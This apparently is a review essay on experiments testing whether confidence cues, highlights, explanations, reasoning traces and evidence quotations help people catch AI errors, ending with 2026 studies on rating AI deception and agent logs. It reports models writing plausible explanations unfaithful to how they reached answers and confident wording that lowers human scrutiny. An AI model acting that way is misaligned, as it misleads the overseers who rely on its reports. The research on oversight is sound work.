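An AI's answer can also begin with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim and colleagues (2024) tested such phrases on 404 people, using eight medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. Villavicencio and colleagues took much of their method from this study. Some participants had no AI but could use any other source. The others saw the AI's answers with no expressions of doubt, with first-person doubt on half of them, or with impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty, but", on half of them.

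Participants who saw AI answers with doubt expressed in the first person were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who saw the same answers without any expressed doubt. Those who saw doubt expressed impersonally were right 67.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than with plain answers. People without the AI were right 74.2% of the time, about the same as the best AI group.

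On questions the AI got wrong, people without its help answered correctly 64.7% of the time, while those who saw its plain answers did so only 33.0% of the time, which is clear over-reliance. First-person expressions of doubt reduced the over-reliance but didn't remove it. Participants answered correctly 52.0% of the time when the AI's wrong answer came with doubt and 43.6% of the time when it came without.

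This success is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers would include expressions of doubt, so those answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The expressions seem to have made people more sceptical even of answers without them, and scepticism helps when half of the answers are wrong.

Expressing doubt helps less when the system is more accurate. In the first-person group, doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Adding doubt at random would therefore leave overall accuracy unchanged if the AI was right about 74% of the time, and reduce it if the AI was right more often. For the impersonal phrases, the changes were 11.7 and 15.2 points, which puts the threshold at about 57%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but many current systems exceed these rates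 on ordinary questions. With such a system, doubt would have to appear mostly on wrong answers to help.

The choice of phrase also strongly affects reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". A model that switched from "pretty sure" to "quite sure" only for style could therefore raise reliance by 40 percentage points without being any more likely to be right.

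In its design guidance, Microsoft suggests "I'm not sure, but it seems…" as one way to convey that an AI might be wrong, citing Kim and colleagues. Microsoft also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their system's actual users.

### Less trust does not mean more checking

Many studies of highlights measure trust, which can fall without anybody finding an error. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults AI-written answers to search questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw orange highlights on text in which the AI had low confidence, sometimes with green highlights on text in which it had high confidence.

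The highlights made people trust the answers less and feel less willing to share them, especially when only orange appeared. Li and Aral conclude that revealing the AI's confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't fully support this conclusion, because nobody saw green highlights alone.

People who saw highlights also clicked less and spent less time on the answers than people who saw the same kind of AI answer without them. The car shoppers, however, sent more queries after seeing red highlights. They had to confirm a specific number that their decision depended on, while Li and Aral's participants only had to rate answers to broad political and social questions. People who doubt an answer may not investigate further if they have no reason to find the truth.

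Newer tools try to mark statements by how likely they are to be true, rather than words by how predictable they are. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes two experiments. In one, by Do and colleagues, highlights based on factuality made answers easier to check and raised trust. In the other, highlights on uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers, so people may mostly have become more likely to reject answers in general.

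An earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), compared ways to display such scores and recommended designs partly because they increased trust, which is a poor reason if the answers are wrong. The researchers wrote both the answers and the scores by hand, so their results can't show whether scores from a real system would help people catch more mistakes.

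### Does the way of drawing uncertainty matter?

Designers can show the same score as a percentage, a bar, a colour or a position on a scale, and there is some evidence that the choice affects people's decisions. Villavicencio and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2023), who found that ordinal displays, which show ranked levels such as low, medium and high, were better at helping people match their use of a model to its reliability. They also cite Lee and Tok (2025), who improved performance by showing uncertainty as distances between cases on a map of how the model represents them.

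Zhang and colleagues wrote their scores as frequencies, such as 8 times out of 10, because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. But everyone who saw a score saw it in this form, so the experiment doesn't show whether percentages would have worked less well.

Programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought would distract them. Most disliked a single score for a whole piece of code, because it would not help them find the bug. Several wanted an explanation with each highlight, since colour alone doesn't show whether to delete a word, replace it or add something next to it. Spatharioti and colleagues found in pilot tests that using more than two colours was less effective than using one or two.

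Two highlighting experiments suggest that whether a signal predicts errors matters more than how designers display it, though this is limited evidence because there are only two experiments and they used different tasks. Spatharioti and colleagues displayed the same signal in different ways, and accuracy was 58% with two colours and 53% with one, both far above the 26% without colours. Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the signal while keeping the display and the amount of highlighting about the same. Highlights based on one signal made programmers no faster than having no highlights, while those based on the other made them about a minute faster than the unhelpful highlights did.

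Where the signal points is probably the second most important factor. The edit highlights were useful partly because they marked the exact token to change, but they also predicted errors far better than token probability did, and the experiment cannot separate the two advantages. Precise location is not enough by itself. Word-level colouring was the most precise display in the medical experiment, but it mainly made people agree more. A predictive signal is not enough either if people can't act on it, as with Zhang and colleagues' well-calibrated scores.

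A signal can look predictive in a test but mislead in use, where errors are rarer. When Nguyen and colleagues had a second model rate the highlights in Highlighted Chain of Thought answers, it gave low ratings to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% in correct ones. If all answers have about the same number of highlights, roughly 70% of the low ratings fall on wrong answers when half of the answers are wrong, but only about 20% do when one in ten is wrong. In the second case, a rater who follows up every low rating will spend most of that time on correct answers.

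## Do explanations and reasoning traces help people reject wrong answers?

Most chatbots give reasons for their answers, and several programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study wanted reasons alongside the highlights. Reasons should help an overseer, because a wrong answer usually rests on a false claim or a bad inference that a careful reader could find. But they may also do harm, because language models write fluent arguments even for wrong answers.

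### When people and AI are equally good

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was usually far more accurate than the people, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants.

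People labelled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Each group had about 100 people, who learned the right answer after every question. Those labelling reviews could earn an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by simply copying the AI.

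One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the text that supported the AI's label. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the option the AI had chosen, even when that option was wrong.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% with highlighting added to those. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects mostly cancelled out.

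Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw explanations did 5% better than people who saw only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing them.

The researchers also tried explaining the case against the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

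### Explanations or sources?

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with the sources behind them. Its 80 participants each judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. For each claim, ChatGPT used ten Wikipedia passages to produce a verdict and a short paragraph explaining it. Its verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims.

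| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against, without a single verdict | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with neither. They took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, its explanations lowered people's accuracy from 49% to 35%, which is clear over-reliance. At these rates, explanations lead to higher accuracy than passages only if the explanations are right more than about 70% of the time.

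Showing the passages alongside the explanation did not clearly solve the problem. Si and colleagues write in their introduction that this combination significantly reduces over-reliance, but by their own test the rise from 35% to 43% could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and each group had only 16 people. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the harm came from the verdict itself.

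The arguments for and against a claim helped people when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong but hurt them when it was right. They would help more than the ordinary explanation only if that explanation were wrong more than 40% of the time. Many people chose whichever side seemed more convincing, and ChatGPT sometimes invented facts for the false side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. He was fifth, but ChatGPT supported the claim by repeating "third" as though Wikipedia had confirmed it.

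Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links to sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong on half of them. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
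|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by about six percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. Half the answers were wrong, and with that mix, links alone gave the highest accuracy, though only about one point higher than links with explanations. If the AI were right more than about 57% of the time, links with explanations would give higher accuracy, but people would still accept more of the AI's mistakes than with links alone.

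Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and participants clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though this difference may partly reflect who chose to click. Even after clicking, people accepted the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked sources were real and mostly accurate.

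Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions may have made people suspicious.

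### Reading the model's own reasoning

Some models write out a long reasoning trace before giving an answer. Companies often show users only a summary of it. Palod and colleagues tested traces on people with a secondary-school education. Few participants could solve the questions, which were physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

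The researchers report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted follows from these two figures:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the full trace, this is 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 55.3%. The last two columns of this table use the same method and the formula for d′:

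| What people saw with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 0.19 |
| A supporting explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 0.46 |
| A summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52.0% | 0.32 |
| The full trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.3% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

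(Palod and colleagues also give acceptance rates directly, including the 75.0% and 54.0% for the trace quoted earlier. They differ from these by less than two points.)

In Palod and colleagues' study, all four kinds of explanation did better than the answer alone at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full trace matched the two-sided arguments on accuracy and did slightly better on d′. These results don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell the difference. Both the two-sided arguments and, by a small margin, the summary led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation, although Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided arguments with doing both.

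The paper reports that traces and supporting explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation. It was 43.9% with the supporting explanation, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided arguments.

The study is too small to rank the aids, because each group of 25 people judged only about 100 wrong answers. People shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which matters most when a missed error would do serious harm. But the 6.5-point difference between them and people shown only the answer is smaller than one standard error.

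Si and colleagues' results suggest a more modest benefit from two-sided arguments. Counting every judgement that matched ChatGPT's verdict as acceptance, d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.74 with the one-sided explanation, 0.76 with the two-sided arguments and 0.91 with the passages. In both experiments, people who saw both sides accepted fewer answers, right or wrong, than people who saw a one-sided explanation, but they were only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

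### Which errors do readers miss?

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which planted errors people notice in step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Each of 800 people saw one example and answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

People flagged 69.0% of the examples with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the examples with no planted error. Missing steps are harder to notice because nothing on the page marks them, though some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common fault in reasoning from the six AI models that Park and colleagues examined.

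People also flagged errors less often when the wording was confident. They flagged an error in 40.5% of examples with confident wording, compared with 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone reduces scrutiny. However, these percentages seem to include examples without errors, since people flagged about 58% of the examples with planted errors on average, which is higher than the percentage for any tone. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to flag anything, rather than worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

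A different layout may make errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four formats: plain text, coloured text that students could step through, lines of simple code, or a graph with arrows from each quantity to the next. Students judged whether each solution was correct and named the faulty step if they thought it was wrong.

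| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Coloured steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column of results is weak evidence because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group, so the interactive formats may simply have made students more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions.

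Finding the faulty step is a better test, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a student who guessed would be right only about one time in five. Students did significantly better on this measure with all three interactive formats than with plain text. The differences between the three interactive formats were not significant. Zhou and colleagues give identical overall test statistics for accuracy, error location and time, which looks like a copying mistake, but they also compared each format with plain text separately. The interactive formats included a summary of the problem and consistent colours for each quantity, so the graph's arrows may not explain the improvement.

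Real reasoning traces can be far longer than seven steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that displays the steps of a long trace and the links between them. Users rated it highly for locating wrong steps but complained that the links became cluttered when one step influenced many others. One user said that working out the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

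### Checking has to be cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make an answer easy to verify. For example, working out whether there is a way through a maze may take a long search, but if the AI draws a route, a person can check whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses no walls confirms that there is a way through. If the route does cross a wall, the explanation is bad, but the maze may still have another way through.

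Readers can't rely on highlighted words to check an AI's judgement of a film review. The AI may highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects and miss the last line, which calls the film terrible. A reader can find that out only by reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with. But a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle a factual question, such as where Einstein was born.

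Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations made the answer easy to verify in five of them, and all five showed complementarity. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it with just the AI's answer and confidence score. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable. They also count a quiz-game experiment as a success, but a paper they co-wrote with Bansal and colleagues lists it among the studies without complementarity.

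The argument still makes sense when the time a check takes is compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose an AI's answers are wrong one time in ten, and every mistake that a person accepts wastes 30 minutes later. A check that catches every mistake saves three minutes per answer on average, so it is worth doing if it takes one minute but not if it takes five. If the AI improves until only one answer in 50 is wrong, the average saving falls to 36 seconds, and even the one-minute check is not worth doing. Much longer checks are worthwhile when a mistake could kill a patient.

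Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, gave people background information they needed to check an AI's answers. One question asked which non-Swedish actress starred in a certain film. The AI answered "Alicia Vikander" and showed a passage about the film that didn't mention she is Swedish. Participants judged ten answers like this, three of them wrong. When a second passage supplied the missing background, agreement with wrong answers fell from 61% to 47%, while agreement with right answers stayed at just under 90%.

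An aid should produce this pattern, but few of the explanations in the other experiments came close. However, the researchers took the extra passages from a dataset that identifies exactly which facts each question needs, and a real system would have to find those passages itself. People still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and highlighting the important sentences did not lower that share further. Making an answer easy to check also doesn't help people who don't check it. Kim and colleagues' participants, for example, could have caught the error about Brazil by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph.

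### A trace may not show how the model got its answer

A model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, but readers often take the explanation as a record of that process. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses gave an at least partly faithful account of how it reached its answers. Palod and colleagues cite research in which the correctness of a reasoning trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

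People's impressions are a poor guide to which explanations are genuine. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the actual traces and for 83.0% of the supporting explanations, which a different model had written afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

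Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can check it. A valid proof shows that a theorem is true, however its author thought of it. Faithfulness matters more to an overseer who wants to know how a system will behave on other cases. If an AI system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a faithful explanation would reveal the problem. An unfaithful one might point to a real tumour instead. A radiologist could then check the tumour and correctly accept the diagnosis, but never learn that the system had relied on the mark.

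## Which parts of an AI fact-checker's output make human raters more accurate?

Jain and colleagues showed different parts of their fact-checker's output to different groups of raters, so they could separate the effect of its verdict from the effect of its reasons. Si and colleagues' experiment couldn't show whether ChatGPT's verdict or its reasons misled people.

### The sentences and the fact-checker

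The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A representative example in the paper is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. The rater has to read the rest of the answer to learn that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen, then check whether both fertilize algae. A sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

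Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. The researchers reviewed a sample of these answers and found them very accurate, but some are probably wrong, most likely those for the hardest sentences.

The raters in the experiments had no such training and came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. If a rater chose "Can't confidently assess", the researchers counted it as a wrong answer. An aid could therefore raise accuracy partly by making raters more willing to give a verdict.

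The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on step-by-step fact-checks written by people. It had to quote the search results word for word and cite at least one quotation for each claim. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and on average about 33 of those runs passed the format check. Raters saw only one of these, the run that a separate scoring model scored highest among those that agreed with the majority verdict. When the majority verdict was wrong, the quotations raters saw therefore came from a run that had reached the wrong conclusion.

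### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

In the first wave of the study, 475 people rated sentences without any aid, which gave about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI.

Routing did better than either. The AI's verdict stood if more than 62% of its valid runs agreed on it, and otherwise the raters' majority vote decided:

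| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Raters' vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The figures in the first row follow from the overall results. Using the AI for the first row and the raters for the second gives 89.3% accuracy, which is significantly better than the AI alone. That is about 30 more sentences correctly judged out of 1,918, with people checking only 15% of the total.

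Routing works only if people beat the AI on an identifiable group of cases. Here, the raters and the AI both did worse on the low-confidence sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points and the raters' by about 11. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so routing by confidence could not have helped.

Routing also means no person checks the sentences above the threshold, and the AI was wrong on about 125 of them. Even if raters judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would reach only 93.5%.

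The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones. The exact value probably isn't crucial, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

### Ten groups, ten screens

The second wave tested whether aids could make raters even more accurate on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The AI was less accurate than the raters on these sentences, so its output could easily have made the raters worse.

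Each participant was in one of ten groups, one of which had no aid. The aided groups learned in a tutorial that the fact-checker made mistakes, and they saw a warning on every screen that its information could be misleading.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | Effect where the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | (61.5% correct) |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change |
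| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | No significant change (64.0% correct) |
| The same, with reasoning | 67–71% | No significant change |
| The same, with reasoning and confidence | 67–71% | No significant change |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Significantly worse |
| Everything | 67–71% | Significantly worse |
| Verdict alone | 67–71% | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | 67–71% | Significantly worse |
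| Two full outputs arguing opposite sides | 64.9% | No significant change |

The ranges are rough estimates from the published regression results. (A caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, and the results for right and wrong verdicts together also come to about 67.4%.)

The evidence-only aid, which showed search results and selected quotations, was the only one that raised overall accuracy significantly. When the AI's verdict was right, raters were correct 79.3% of the time with this aid and 71.3% without it. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time with the aid and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

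Choosing quotations for raters seems to have helped them. Raters who got only the raw search results took longer per sentence than any other group and scored 68.7%, though the difference between them and the group given quotations could be due to chance. All the aids slowed raters down. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters with quotations may have followed the links more often, in which case the quotations helped by encouraging people to check.

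It is less clear that adding reasoning to the quotations reduced accuracy. The evidence-only group was significantly more accurate than the group that saw a verdict with a confidence score and the group that saw two opposing outputs, but its lead over the other aided groups was not significant.

### What a verdict does to the raters' answers

Raters who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts were right 69.8% of the time, which looks like a small improvement on 67.3%. But the regression results imply that they were right only about 45% of the time where the AI was wrong, and therefore about 86% of the time where it was right. The measures from signal detection theory show how this differs from the effect of evidence alone:

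| What raters saw | Matched a right verdict | Matched a wrong verdict | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 71.3% | 38.5% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 36.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | about 86% | about 55% | about 0.95 | about −0.60 |

Here, a rater "accepts" a verdict by giving the same answer as the AI, even if the rater had not seen the verdict. The quotations mostly helped raters tell where the AI was right, while the reasoning and verdicts mostly made raters more likely to agree with it.

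At these rates, showing reasoning and verdicts would make raters more accurate than showing quotations alone only if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of the low-confidence ones, which would explain why Jain and colleagues found that a different aid helped most on each set. Showing the verdict helped most on the full set, where raters were less needed because no aided group was more accurate than the AI alone.

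Telling raters that the AI was unsure did not prevent over-reliance. Confidence scores appeared as a level and a percentage, such as "low (65%)", and were 62% or less for all 280 sentences. Where the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with its low score still did significantly worse than unaided raters. Warnings didn't prevent over-reliance either, but every aided group had them, so the experiment can't show whether it would have been worse without them.

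The same imbalance appears in other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI help on low-confidence items raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong.

### How strong is the case for showing only evidence?

Jain and colleagues compared nine aids with the same unaided group and reported no correction for multiple comparisons. Testing many aids makes it more likely that one will appear to help by chance. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result as strong as the one for evidence (p = 0.023) could be as high as 19%. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0056 here, and the result for evidence does not meet it.

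The results for the two screens that combined reasoning with verdicts do. Their harm where the AI was wrong had p-values below 0.001, so the study provides better evidence that these screens mislead raters than that quotations help them. (The harm from a verdict with a confidence score, at p = 0.042, would not survive the correction.)

A further test offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any group:

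| What raters saw | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 67.1% |

With the accuracy bonus, the advantage of showing evidence shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer statistically significant. Unaided raters with a bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), perhaps because they searched harder. But raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, which is discouraging because earlier research had found that paying people for accuracy reduces over-reliance.

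The measure of over-reliance also depends on whether the AI's final verdict was right, and Jain and colleagues point out that some of the groups never saw that verdict. A run can find good quotations and draw the wrong conclusion from them, in which case a rater who trusts the quotations will get the right answer. It can also reach the right verdict from a poor source. The finding that evidence did not hurt raters' accuracy where the verdict was wrong still means that the quotations from those runs were not misleading on average. It doesn't show how raters respond to misleading quotations, and a better test would sort the sentences by the quality of the evidence.

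### When the raters had more practice

The third wave was open to people who had taken part before, and some raters had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The raters were split into four groups and rated all 1,918 sentences. The first group had no aid, the second had search results and quotations, the third had those plus reasoning and verdicts, and the fourth saw everything.

Unaided raters were now right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly above the 73.3% that second-wave raters scored with evidence. Raters shown evidence were no longer significantly more accurate than those working alone. A plausible reason is that the quotations save raters from finding a good source, which helps less once they have learned how to find one.

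The full display made raters less accurate on the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw it were right on 70.0% of them, four points lower than raters with no aid (p = 0.004). This difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of groups compared. When the display left out the confidence score, the drop was smaller and not significant.

Jain and colleagues conclude that an aid has to change as its users improve. The study did not randomly assign raters to get more practice, so although practice is the most obvious explanation for the better scores, the raters who came back may have been more capable or motivated from the start. Some also took part in more than one group, so what they learned with one aid may have affected their work with another.

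The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The paper gives the accuracy of the first-wave majority vote as 80.6% in the main text but 84.7% in the appendix. Accuracy in the third wave was 85.8%, so the vote improved by either 5.2 or 1.1 percentage points. Smaller panels may have lowered the third-wave figure.

Companies that employ raters should probably give more weight to the third wave than to the second, because someone who checks facts every week is more like a returning participant than a newcomer with an hour's experience. The study gives little reason to expect that evidence would help such a rater, and some reason to expect that a full display would do harm.

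### Did evidence really raise routing to 91.3%?

In the paper's headline result, routing with evidence-assisted raters reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided raters. The two groups also differed in experience. The second-wave experiment had too few ratings per sentence for a useful vote, so the researchers reran the evidence-only aid, opened it to all previous participants, and compared these raters with the unaided newcomers of the first wave.

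| Who judged the low-confidence sentences | Ratings per sentence | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, no aid | 5.5 | 89.3% |
| Evidence repeated, returning raters allowed | 6.4 | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no aid | 3.6 | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence | 3.6 | 90.5% |
| Third wave, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 3.6 | 89.3% |
| Third wave, everything | 3.6 | 88.9% |

Unaided routing rose from 89.3% to 90.3% between the first and third waves, so half of the two-point gain also appeared without any aid. Comparing the repeated evidence experiment's 91.3% with that 90.3% would also be unfair, because its panels were nearly twice the size of those in the third wave and larger panels vote more accurately. The comparison within the third wave avoids both problems and puts evidence ahead by 0.2 points, or about four sentences in 1,918. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice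 may have contributed to the high score in the repeated experiment.

The evidence for routing itself is stronger. Routing with unaided raters beat the AI alone in both waves, by 1.6 and 2.6 points, and most of the third-wave gain occurred without the aids.

### Routing with a better AI

Newer models may leave less for raters to do. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied a similar division of labour, using statements from a database of true and false claims. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and learned the right answer after each judgement.

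The rule for routing can be stated exactly. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and suppose that it is well calibrated. Somebody who simply follows the AI will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see x. A case should go to a person only if:

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

In an invented example, the AI gives one statement a probability of 0.95 and another 0.55. If people who see these numbers are right 88% of the time on statements like the first and 70% on statements like the second, the AI should judge the first statement and a person should judge the second.

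Agarwal and colleagues found that people were less accurate than the AI when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy was to automate those cases and send the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's probability, though showing the probability added almost nothing. Jain and colleagues' raters were likewise no more accurate overall when shown a verdict and a confidence score on low-confidence sentences. Neither result is evidence against showing quotations, which Agarwal and colleagues did not test as an aid.

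In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate combines the new model's probabilities with the original participants' behaviour, so it assumes that people would respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produced it. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker also used an older model, and with a current one, people might be able to beat it on far fewer than 280 sentences.

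## Does assistance still help on deception, reasoning and agent-safety tasks?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI help still makes raters more accurate on tasks like deciding whether an AI assistant is deceiving a user or whether a robot should carry out a plan. Raters can't settle these questions by finding a good source, as they usually could in the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues.

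The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues, came out in May. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including logic puzzles, long stories, graduate-level science, factual questions that need a web search, and transcripts in which an AI system may have been deceiving someone. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered the questions.

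In October, Shi and colleagues, an overlapping team, published results on 3,957 questions from eight datasets they chose for their relevance to safety. For some questions, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, an agent's log looked suspicious, or a household robot should refuse a task. Others involved reasoning, cultural knowledge or choosing between two replies. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, nine per question: three without an aid and three with each of two aids. The AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

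### Shortlists and subtasks

Both studies tested versions of the same two aids. The first is a shortlist of the model's most likely answers, each with a brief argument for it. In one study, GPT-5-mini listed two answers. Shi and colleagues' version listed up to three, in random order and without showing the model's confidence, so that raters would not just defer to the model's top answer.

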